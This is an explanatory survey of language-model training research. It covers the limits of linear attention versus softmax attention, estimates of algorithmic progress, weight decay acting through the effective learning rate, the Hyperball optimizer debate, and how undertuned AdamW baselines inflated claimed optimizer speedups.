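Dao and Gu used this duality to design an algorithm that splits the text into blocks and combines the two forms. It ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's core computation and allowed a much larger state. For this, they had to restrict A_t to a single number, whereas Mamba lets each entry of the state fade at its own rate. The resulting model, Mamba-2, is therefore slightly less expressive in principle, but with 2.7 billion parameters it outperformed a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same data.

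### Where the equivalence stops

Dao and Gu state in a footnote that their result covers only certain kinds of attention, and ordinary softmax attention is not one of them. In the example, softmax turns the scores 2 and 3 into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the output is (0.81, 1.73) instead of (6, 8). Writing exp(k·q) as a dot product of transformed keys and queries would require vectors with infinitely many entries, and therefore an infinite state. A fixed state also has limited room, because at most d keys of dimension d can be perpendicular to one another. With more keys than that, looking up one value also returns parts of others.

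*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a task in which a small model must use a key to select the right rule. Networks with softmax attention in the first of two layers scored 0.83 to 0.93 when they had enough capacity, while networks with only linear attention stayed below 0.46.

The gap in recall between linear and softmax attention is easy to miss in ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained four modern forms of linear attention and a softmax transformer, each with about 340 million parameters. On most of the text, their losses differed by at most 0.04. Where the model could complete a rare pair of words by recalling it from earlier in the text, linear attention's loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than the softmax transformer's. Such cases make up 1.7% of the text,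 so they barely affect the average loss.

The prompt also mattered. When Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answer in a supporting document and asked the original question, the softmax model gave the new answer 16% of the time and the best linear model 14%. When they instead prompted with the four words just before the answer, the figures were 74% and 60%.

Limited storage does not fully explain why linear attention has weaker recall than softmax attention. After direct training on a recall task, a single linear layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 associations. When Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the last fifth of language-model training to reward recall more strongly, linear attention caught up with a softmax model on distant word pairs, though its performance elsewhere fell slightly. The softmax model had standard training and might also have improved with the same change.

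### How much architectures have gained

Training has become much more efficient even though most modifications add little. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The estimate used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times over that period.

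Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular changes. In small models, most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Combining the improvements that individual papers report can therefore overstate progress even when each one is real.

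They then looked for changes whose benefit grows with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−a) for an old design and C^(−b) for a new one, where C is compute. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving grows as C^(b/a − 1). If a and b are equal, the saving is the same multiple at every scale. If b is 25% larger than a, every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 10.

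Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one target loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Undoing four changes made to transformers since 2017 barely altered how quickly loss fell as compute increased. The other change whose benefit grew with scale was Chinchilla, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

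Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute predicted for 2023 by the trend among notable models. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The estimate by Ho and colleagues differs from this total by a factor of 6.5.

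These figures depend on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, and that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, concedes that that estimate could be badly off too, because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

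Here too, the baseline may be undertuned. Gundlach and colleagues took their LSTM set-up largely from Melis and colleagues and tuned the learning rate equally for each design, but they acknowledge that a thorough hyperparameter search at every model size might narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

A modernized LSTM does much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM with Llama-style transformers in 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM, whose matrix memory works much like the recurrence above, had a lower loss for the same compute throughout the range. Both designs used a training recipe derived from earlier xLSTM work, which may have favoured xLSTM, and an average loss can hide the weakness at recall that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured.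 Still, the result suggests that the large gain since the LSTM is over one old recurrent design, not over recurrence in general.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers activate only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because training runs keep getting larger, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

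Better data may account for more of the gain than better architectures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At their largest compute budget, which was still small, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The test favours some datasets because it consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on a dataset rich in code, patents and scientific papers scored worse than models trained on web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han also think many changes to models mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

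## Weight decay, normalization and the effective learning rate

Writing a weight matrix as U + bV changes the effective learning rate by a fixed factor, but in networks with normalization layers, which include nearly all modern ones, the effective learning rate can drift throughout training even when the nominal one stays constant. Research in 2017 found that weight decay in such networks works mainly by altering the effective learning rate. In 2026 this finding became central to a debate about Hyperball, a type of optimizer for language models that may owe its advantage to a hidden learning rate schedule.

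### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

A normalization layer rescales the numbers that pass through it to a standard size. In batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, a unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, and the layer turns the result into

γ · (x·w − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x·w over a batch of examples, and γ and β are learned parameters. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4 and 6 for three examples. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalized values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the weights gives 4, 8 and 12, but the mean and standard deviation also double, so the normalized values stay the same. Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single example, so its normalized values stay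 the same when the layer's whole weight matrix doubles.

The loss is therefore scale-invariant in these weights: L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c. Write ∇L(W) for the gradient at W. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

∇L(W)·W = 0

so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to W instead gives c∇L(cW) = ∇L(W), or

∇L(cW) = ∇L(W) / c

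so larger weights have smaller gradients.

Only the direction of W affects the output, so it is natural to measure a step by the angle it turns W. Let r be the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and let g be the size the gradient would have if r were 1. The actual gradient has size g/r, so gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by ηg/r at a right angle to W. Dividing by the length of W gives ηg/r², which for small steps is approximately the angle in radians, so the effective learning rate is η/r².

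The loss L = w₁² / (w₁² + w₂²) depends only on the ratio of its two weights. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and a step with learning rate 0.4 leads to (0.8, 1.2), which turns the weight vector by 11.3 degrees. At (2, 2) the loss is the same, but the gradient is only (0.25, −0.25). The same learning rate leads to (1.9, 2.1), a turn of 2.9 degrees, about a quarter as large. An optimizer whose updates have a fixed size would add (−0.2, 0.2) at either point. From (2, 2) it would reach (1.8, 2.2), a turn of 5.7 degrees, about half the turn from (1, 1). For such optimizers the effective learning rate is η/r, the learning rate divided by the weight norm. Adam behaves much like this because it divides by gradient size.

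The first step in the example raised the squared norm of W from 2 to 2.08, because a step at a right angle to W always makes W longer. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing, so the effective learning rate falls even when the nominal rate is constant.

### Weight decay as a control on step size

Weight decay raises the effective learning rate of scale-invariant weights by holding down their norm. It is usually explained as preventing overfitting, because small weights keep a network simple. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that this explanation cannot be right for scale-invariant weights, since shrinking them does not change the network's function.

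The two forces eventually balance. With weight decay of strength λ, each step multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, which lowers r² by about 2ηλr². The gradient step adds η²g²/r². Setting these equal gives r⁴ = ηg²/(2λ), and so

η/r² = √(2ηλ) / g

At equilibrium, the effective learning rate depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay λ, so doubling one and halving the other changes only the norm of the weights. In experiments on small images, van Laarhoven found that the best learning rate for gradient descent was inversely proportional to λ, as this predicts. Rescaling the weights to norm 1 after every step made the choice of λ almost irrelevant, except when λ was large.

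Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. Weight decay raised the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They also trained the network without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled the weights of every normalized layer to the norm they had at the same point in the run with weight decay. This rescaling does not affect the network's predictions, only the size of later steps, yet it recovered almost all of the accuracy gain. Adding weight decay to the output layer, which had no normalization, recovered the rest.

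The run without weight decay was an unfair baseline because its effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data, even though its nominal schedule was the same. Anyone who compared the two runs without accounting for this would have attributed the gain to a preference for small weights, when it came from larger steps.

Weight decay has other effects where scale invariance does not apply. Zhang and colleagues also studied K-FAC, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. When they used K-FAC to train a network without normalization, weight decay raised the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 89.6%. They traced the benefits of weight decay with K-FAC to two different mechanisms.

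### Exchanging weight decay for a growing learning rate

If weight decay acts through the step size, some learning rate schedule should be able to replace it. Li and Arora (2019) proved in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that a seemingly absurd schedule, in which the learning rate grows exponentially, can do this.

Without momentum (a running average of past gradients that many optimizers use), the proof takes a few lines. Let ρ = 1 − ηλ, so that training with weight decay follows W_(t+1) = ρW_t − η∇L(W_t). Define V_t = W_t / ρᵗ, which has the same direction as W_t and therefore gives the same network. Dividing the update by ρᵗ⁺¹ gives

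V_(t+1) = V_t − ηρ^(−t−1) ∇L(W_t)

Because W_t = ρᵗV_t, the gradient at W_t is the gradient at V_t divided by ρᵗ. Hence

V_(t+1) = V_t − ηρ^(−2t−1) ∇L(V_t)

This is gradient descent with no weight decay and a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/ρ² at every step.

With momentum coefficient γ, the same result holds with ρ replaced by α, the larger root of x² − (1 + γ − ηλ)x + γ = 0. The theorem requires a loss that is scale-invariant in all the trained weights, a constant learning rate, matching starting values for the momentum, and ηλ of at most (1 − √γ)². In typical settings, ηλ is about 2% of that limit. If the researcher lowers the original learning rate in stages, the momentum needs a one-time correction at the start of each stage, though omitting the correction made little difference on CIFAR-10.

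For a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the learning rate in the equivalent schedule grows by 0.1% per step. In Li and Arora's experiment, this came to 48% per pass through the data, or more than 40 trillion-fold over 80 passes. They made the network scale-invariant by freezing its output layer and the γ and β of its normalization layers. With the growing schedule, it trained much as it did with ordinary weight decay. Weight decay is still more practical, because the growing schedule makes the weights grow exponentially too, and they can eventually become too large for the computer's number format.

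Rescaling can also mislead measurements of a finished network. Many researchers have proposed that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that, in networks whose units output max(0, z), rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the curvature of the loss but not the function the network computes. For example, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero at both (1, 1) and (0.1, 10), but its second derivative with respect to w₁ is 2 at the first point and 200 at the second. This result rules out several popular measures of flatness as explanations of generalization, but it doesn't rule out the idea that flatness matters.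 Later work, such as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), looked for measures that rescaling cannot change.

### Hyperball: fixing the norm directly

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, proposed to replace weight decay with a direct constraint. Hyperball is a wrapper around an existing optimizer. It keeps each weight matrix at its initial norm R and gives every update a fixed size relative to R:

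W_new = R · N( W − ηR · N(u) )

Here u is the underlying optimizer's update, and N divides a matrix by its norm. The weights move along the surface of a sphere, and η directly sets the angle of each step. With η = 0.01 and an update at a right angle to W, each step turns the weights by about 0.57 degrees. Wen's team applied this to the attention and feed-forward matrices of transformers and trained the remaining parameters with Adam. They named the Adam-based version AdamH and the Muon-based version MuonH. Muon is a newer optimizer whose updates have a nearly fixed size.

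Their main result is that MuonH gives a 20–30% speedup over weight decay baselines in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, where speedup means the extra training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Muon with ordinary weight decay already gains about 10% by that measure, so Hyperball accounts for roughly 9 to 18%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but that comparison changes the underlying optimizer as well as the constraint, and both runs used hand-picked hyperparameters.

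A sweep on a model with 130 million parameters isolates the constraint better. Wen and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for MuonH and Muon with weight decay, at training lengths from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens (words or word pieces). MuonH reached the lower loss at every length. Results were mixed on a public benchmark that fixes the model and data and counts the steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. AdamH needed 4,875 steps and AdamW 5,625, although the AdamW entry was a single run. MuonH and a tuned Muon with weight decay both needed 3,325.

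Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to choose. When Wen's team varied a model's depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with about 3 for AdamW and about 4 for Muon with weight decay.

### Matching the optimizers step by step

MuonH typically starts more slowly than Muon with weight decay and overtakes it late in training. This may be because the constraint leads the weights in better directions, or only because it changes how fast they turn. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tried to distinguish between these explanations.

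They first needed a more general measure of step size, because an update that includes momentum is not exactly perpendicular to the weights. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the weights W and the update U, and write |W| and |U| for their norms. One step with weight decay turns the weights by an angle φ, where

tan φ = η|U|√(1 − c²) / ( (1 − ηλ)|W| − ηc|U| )

Dividing the angle by |U| gives what they call the angular effective learning rate. When c is zero and ηλ is small, this rate reduces to η/|W|, the familiar η/r. In their runs, c settled at a slowly changing negative value and had little direct effect on the angle. This is evidence against the idea that Hyperball helps mainly by removing the part of each update that only lengthens the weights.

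The main experiment changed only the learning rate. Xiao's team ran MuonH and recorded its angular effective learning rate at every step. They then ran Muon with weight decay. Before each update, they measured |W|, |U| and c, solved the formula for the η that would give the recorded rate, and used that η. They also did the reverse, making MuonH follow the rates of Muon with weight decay.

In both directions, the validation loss followed the other optimizer's curve "to a substantial degree". Muon with weight decay now had MuonH's slow start and late gains, and MuonH no longer did. The match was not exact, and Xiao and colleagues did not quantify the remaining difference. They tested only versions of Muon on dense language models, and mostly compared pretraining loss rather than performance on practical tasks.

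Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) quantified a similar test in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. When they adjusted the learning rate of Muon with weight decay so that its effective learning rate matched that of MuonH, the two loss curves differed by 0.0012 on average, excluding the first 7,500 steps, which include a brief period when the curves did not match. By comparison, changing only the random seed in their standard set-up moved the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. They also fitted a formula for the loss to runs without Hyperball and used it to predict the loss in two runs with Hyperball. Its typical error was 0.021 with the effective learning rate as input and 0.251 with the nominal one.

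The effective learning rate accurately summarizes how loss falls in the networks Liu and colleagues tested, but scale invariance alone does not explain the close match. Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, because skip connections, the output layer and the trained gains in normalization layers all depend on scale. Freezing those gains makes the network more scale-invariant, yet in a related experiment it raised the average mismatch from 0.005 to 0.018.

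Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *HyperTransfer* that an ordinary optimizer and its Hyperball version can follow identical paths when the network is exactly scale-invariant. Besides matching the learning rate, the proof has to rescale each gradient before adding it to the momentum, because momentum combines gradients from steps at which the weights had different norms. Xiao's team did not rescale the gradients, which may account for some of their remaining mismatch.

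### Whether a built-in schedule is an improvement

Even if Hyperball's benefit comes from its schedule of effective learning rates, one could still argue that it is a better optimizer, because nobody using Muon had found that schedule. The schedule that Xiao's team used with Muon would have been very hard to find by hand, since it sets a separate learning rate for each matrix at each step. They obtained it by running MuonH first. Yuan and colleagues derived a formula that computes the required rate during training from the current norms, but a version of Muon that uses this formula is in effect Hyperball expressed in different variables.

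The argument is sound if the claim is that Hyperball is a better default. It does not show that constraining the weights to a sphere is better in itself, or how much of the gain would come from a simpler change to the baseline's schedule. Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that such a change can produce much of the gain. They trained a transformer with both optimizers, tuned the peak learning rate separately for each, and varied how far the rate fell by the end of training. The table shows the final validation loss.

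| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | Muon | MuonH |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for both, nominal | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| 10% nominal for Muon, 4.7% for MuonH | 3.238 | 3.221 |
| Zero for both | 3.217 | 3.213 |

The tie in the first row is not a fair comparison, because the two effective learning rates differed. The norm of Muon's weights changed during training, so its effective learning rate fell to an average of 4.7% of the peak, while MuonH's fell to exactly 10%. Matching the effective learning rates, as in the second row, gave MuonH a lead of 0.017. When Yuan's team transferred MuonH's schedule to Muon, Muon also reached 3.221. This is weaker evidence than it seems that ordinary Muon can use the schedule, because their version computed its gradients with the weights rescaled to Hyperball's norm, which makes the two runs agree algebraically for any network. The experiments by Xiao's and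 Liu's teams are a better test because they did not rescale the weights.

The third row matters more for the practical question. Ordinary Muon reached 3.217 when its learning rate fell to zero, which is a simple, well-known choice. That is below the 3.221 that MuonH reached in the second row. When both rates fell to zero, MuonH still led, but by only 0.004, less than the variation between seeds that Liu's team measured in their own set-up. MuonH's lead in the second row may be useful to people who need a final rate above zero, for example because they plan to continue training later.

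The schedule that comes with Hyperball is not the best one available either. On the public benchmark, Xiao and colleagues cut MuonH's steps from 3,325 to 3,150 by lowering its learning rate faster early on. In other runs, aggressive schedules of this kind helped MuonH at first but let Muon overtake it later. Without Hyperball, Liu's team reached a lower final loss than ordinary weight decay by keeping the norm close to that of a run with weight decay at first and letting it grow faster towards the end. A comparison that uses MuonH's best schedule should therefore include an equally large search for Muon with weight decay.

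Hyperball is easier to tune however that comparison turns out. It removes weight decay as a hyperparameter for the matrices it constrains, and the best learning rate transfers better from small models to large ones. In 2017, van Laarhoven recommended fixing the norm partly because it left one fewer hyperparameter to tune. Despite their criticism, Xiao's team did not consider Hyperball "merely incremental". They proposed using it to study learning rate schedules, since its effective learning rate stays nearly proportional to the one the researcher sets.

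## Optimizers for pretraining: speedups over an undertuned baseline

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for most of the past decade, although many papers have announced replacements that train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Hyperball's lead over Muon came largely from a hidden learning rate schedule. Many other new optimizers showed large speedups because researchers compared them with an AdamW baseline that used a poorly chosen learning rate. With equal tuning, a smaller gain remains, mostly for a family of optimizers that includes Muon.

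### Momentum, AdamW and Muon

Momentum keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients g and steps along it:

m_new = γ · m_old + g

W_new = W_old − η · m_new

Momentum speeds up steady movement and damps oscillation. With γ = 0.9, a gradient that stays at 1 builds m up to 10, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 makes m alternate between about 0.53 and −0.53.

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of its square:

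W_new = W_old − η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλ · W_old

The last term is weight decay. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, momentum moves the first 100 times as far as the second, but AdamW moves both by the same amount.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a weight matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition writes the momentum matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which give M's strength along each direction. Muon replaces all the singular values with 1 and steps along UVᵀ. Take

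M = [2 1; 1 2]

Its singular values are 3 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Muon's update is [1 0; 0 1], which is equally strong along both. If the gradients are steady, AdamW's update is [1 1; 1 1], which has no effect along (1, −1).

Calculating the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which consists of a few matrix multiplications. After scaling M down, it repeatedly applies a polynomial that turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With the textbook choice a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 1.00 over four rounds. Muon uses different coefficients and runs five rounds. AdamW usually still trains the word vectors, the output layer and any parameters that are not matrices.

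Muon is also close to Shampoo, a method from 2018. Shampoo replaces the gradient matrix G with L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4), where L and R are the sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG over many steps. If L and R include only the current step, the two factors cancel the singular values of G and leave UVᵀ, which is Muon's update without momentum.

### When one optimizer can imitate another

Some optimizers contain others as special cases. Momentum with γ = 0 is ordinary gradient descent. Adam can imitate momentum if ε is very large and the learning rate grows with it. Setting Adam's learning rate to εη gives the step

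εη · m / (√v + ε) = η · m / (√v/ε + 1)

As ε grows, √v/ε approaches 0 and the step approaches ηm. For the two weights with gradients 1 and 0.01, ε = 100 gives steps in a ratio of 99 to 1, nearly the same as momentum's 100 to 1.

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) argues that, with enough tuning, an optimizer cannot do worse than any optimizer it includes. One optimizer includes another if, for every setting of the second, some sequence of settings makes the first one's updates approach the second one's. Adam includes momentum in this sense, so if a study ranks Adam below momentum, its search must have missed the settings that make Adam behave like momentum.

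Choi and colleagues reran an image classification experiment from a well-known 2017 study by Ashia Wilson and colleagues, which had found such a ranking. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam did worse, as before. When they also tuned momentum and ε, gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop (a relative of Adam) and Adam reached nearly identical error rates. In their own experiments on four tasks, no optimizer did worse than one it included as a special case, within the error bars. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude, so leaving ε at its default amounts to testing a different optimizer.

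Optimizers can still differ in quality under this argument. On a transformer language model, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a target error. Inclusion also gives no ranking between Adam and another optimizer when neither contains the other. Choi and colleagues chose search ranges separately for each task after preliminary experiments, so their results apply to practitioners who already know roughly which hyperparameter values to try.

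Soon afterwards, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) ran a larger comparison in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, testing 15 popular optimizers on eight problems, with four tuning budgets and four learning rate schedules, in 53,760 runs. No optimizer won consistently, and trying several at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. They suggested that optimizers have different implicit learning rate schedules, so switching optimizers resembles switching schedules. They warned that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise". They did not test transformers, for which Choi and colleagues had found that the choice of optimizer mattered, so a later method could still be a real improvement for language models.

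### Eleven optimizers with tuned settings

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the optimizers proposed since then were such improvements. The study, first released in September 2025 and revised in October 2026, preceded the Hyperball work. It covers 11 optimizers, including AdamW, and models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The models were trained on one, two, four or eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

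Tuning every hyperparameter in every setting would have been too expensive, so they worked in three phases:

1. In six of the smaller settings, they tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer. They varied one at a time over a grid, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing improved. In one AdamW example, a longer warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch size then lowered it to 3.263.
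2. In six more settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with model size or amount of text. AdamW had four of these and Muon had one, the learning rate.
3. They fitted a formula for how the best values change with scale and used it to choose settings for the largest models. For AdamW, a full search at 1.2 billion parameters improved on the formula's choice by no more than 0.003.

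As in the Hyperball study, they measured speedup in training tokens, so a speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW would need 1.4 times as many. The table compares published claims with their results.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
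| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |

The highest speedup in any setting was 1.4x. Soap's published claim was the most accurate, and its inventors were among the few who had run a separate hyperparameter search for the baseline.

Much of the difference between claimed and measured speedups came from the learning rate used for AdamW, the baseline. Many optimizer papers had copied their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

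Suppose AdamW with the copied recipe needs 10 billion tokens to reach some loss, and a new optimizer needs 5 billion. The claimed speedup is 10 / 5 = 2. If a better learning rate lets AdamW reach the same loss with 5 billion tokens, the speedup is 5 / 5 = 1, so the new optimizer is no faster. In general, the remaining speedup is the claimed speedup divided by the factor by which tuning speeds up the baseline. If tuning had made AdamW only 1.5 times as fast, the remaining speedup would be 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33.

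This calculation assumes that the new optimizer was already well tuned. If tuning improves it too, it regains some of its lead, so a copied recipe can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. In this example, a real speedup of 1.4 over the tuned baseline would mean that the new optimizer needs only about 3.6 billion tokens.

*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), by Mingze Wang and colleagues, is one of the papers that Wen and colleagues list as using the GPT-3 recipe. It proposes giving each type of layer its own learning rate and reports a 1.92x speedup over AdamW on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues describe their AdamW baseline as well tuned. The benchmark did not include their method, so its advantage over a retuned baseline has not been measured.

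Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make a comparison fair, because the same hyperparameter can have different effects in different optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value of 0.1 would handicap Kron and Lion. In one of the larger tests, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its advantage over MARS.

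Comparing losses before training ends can also rank optimizers wrongly. While the learning rate is high, the loss fluctuates around a level that it can drop below only once the rate falls. This late drop is larger for some optimizers than for others, and their loss curves can cross several times as the rate falls. Raising weight decay, for example, can make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

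### Why the gain shrinks with model size

The methods that held up best, including Muon, Soap and Kron, all multiply gradients by matrices instead of rescaling each weight separately. Their advantage over AdamW grew with the amount of training text but shrank as models got larger. A speedup of 1.4 saves 29% of the training text, while one of 1.1 saves 9%. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap no longer clearly beat NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. After training on 193 billion tokens, Muon averaged 66.98 on ten practical tests, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

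Muon and Soap also do more computation per step. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation keeps this overhead below 10%. An overhead close to that limit would cancel a 1.1-times advantage in tokens, but the overhead may well be smaller in large runs.

From 16 runs, they extrapolated that AdamW would slightly outperform Muon at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text. That is far larger than their largest model, and tuning could also explain some of the decline in Muon's lead. They checked the formula for hyperparameters with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, Muon's lead would shrink for a reason unrelated to the algorithm. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites work in which the gains from matrix-based optimizers disappeared when researchers scaled the learning rate and weight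 decay incorrectly. It also cites an estimate that Muon is up to twice as efficient as AdamW when both are trained with the best division of compute between model size and text.

### A benchmark with a different ranking

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also carefully compared 11 optimizers and ranked them differently. They trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which is designed to reduce the noise in each update. Soap beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones.

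Both studies found that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should fall to a very small value. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon, which applied no weight decay to the matrices it trained, did much worse than a version that applied it. They also found that settings built into popular software, including very weak weight decay and a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, could change whether AdamW or Soap performed better.

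Wen and colleagues offer two explanations for the different rankings. The first is batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens in their most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients. Methods that average gradients over time should gain most when the noise is high, which could favour AdEMAMix and MARS.

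This does not fit the results for MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS performed poorly with their smallest batches and improved as batches grew. It came second at 720 million parameters, where batches contained a million tokens.

The second explanation is better supported. At the larger sizes, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best. When Semenov's team swept learning rates on a smaller model, Soap and Muon with weight decay both did best at 0.002, the highest value tried, so the optimum may have been higher. Choi and colleagues had guarded against this problem by checking that their best settings were never at the edge of the search range.

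A wider search might have moved Soap and Muon up, but not necessarily to first place. Wen's team did not test AdEMAMix, so neither study compares it with a Muon tuned over the wider range.

### Tests on larger models in 2026

Companies have since trained much larger models with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use it or a variant. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that can force developers to restart a run from an earlier point. Developers have good reason to avoid wasting compute on such expensive runs, so their choice of Muon is evidence that it works at this scale. But that choice doesn't measure a speedup, because developers rarely repeat a full run with a tuned AdamW.

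*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It covers two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. On the smaller model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the baseline's batch size and kept its lead when its batches were two or three times as large, while AdamW became unstable as batches grew. On the larger model, Muon had a lower loss and no spikes with batches twice the size of AdamW's.

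Larger batches let developers spread each step over more machines and finish training sooner, a benefit that token counts don't measure. However, the comparison on the 30-billion-parameter model used an existing AdamW run as the baseline, so it is unclear how much retuning AdamW would have narrowed the gap. Still, these results cast doubt on the extrapolation that AdamW would generally win at 7 billion parameters.

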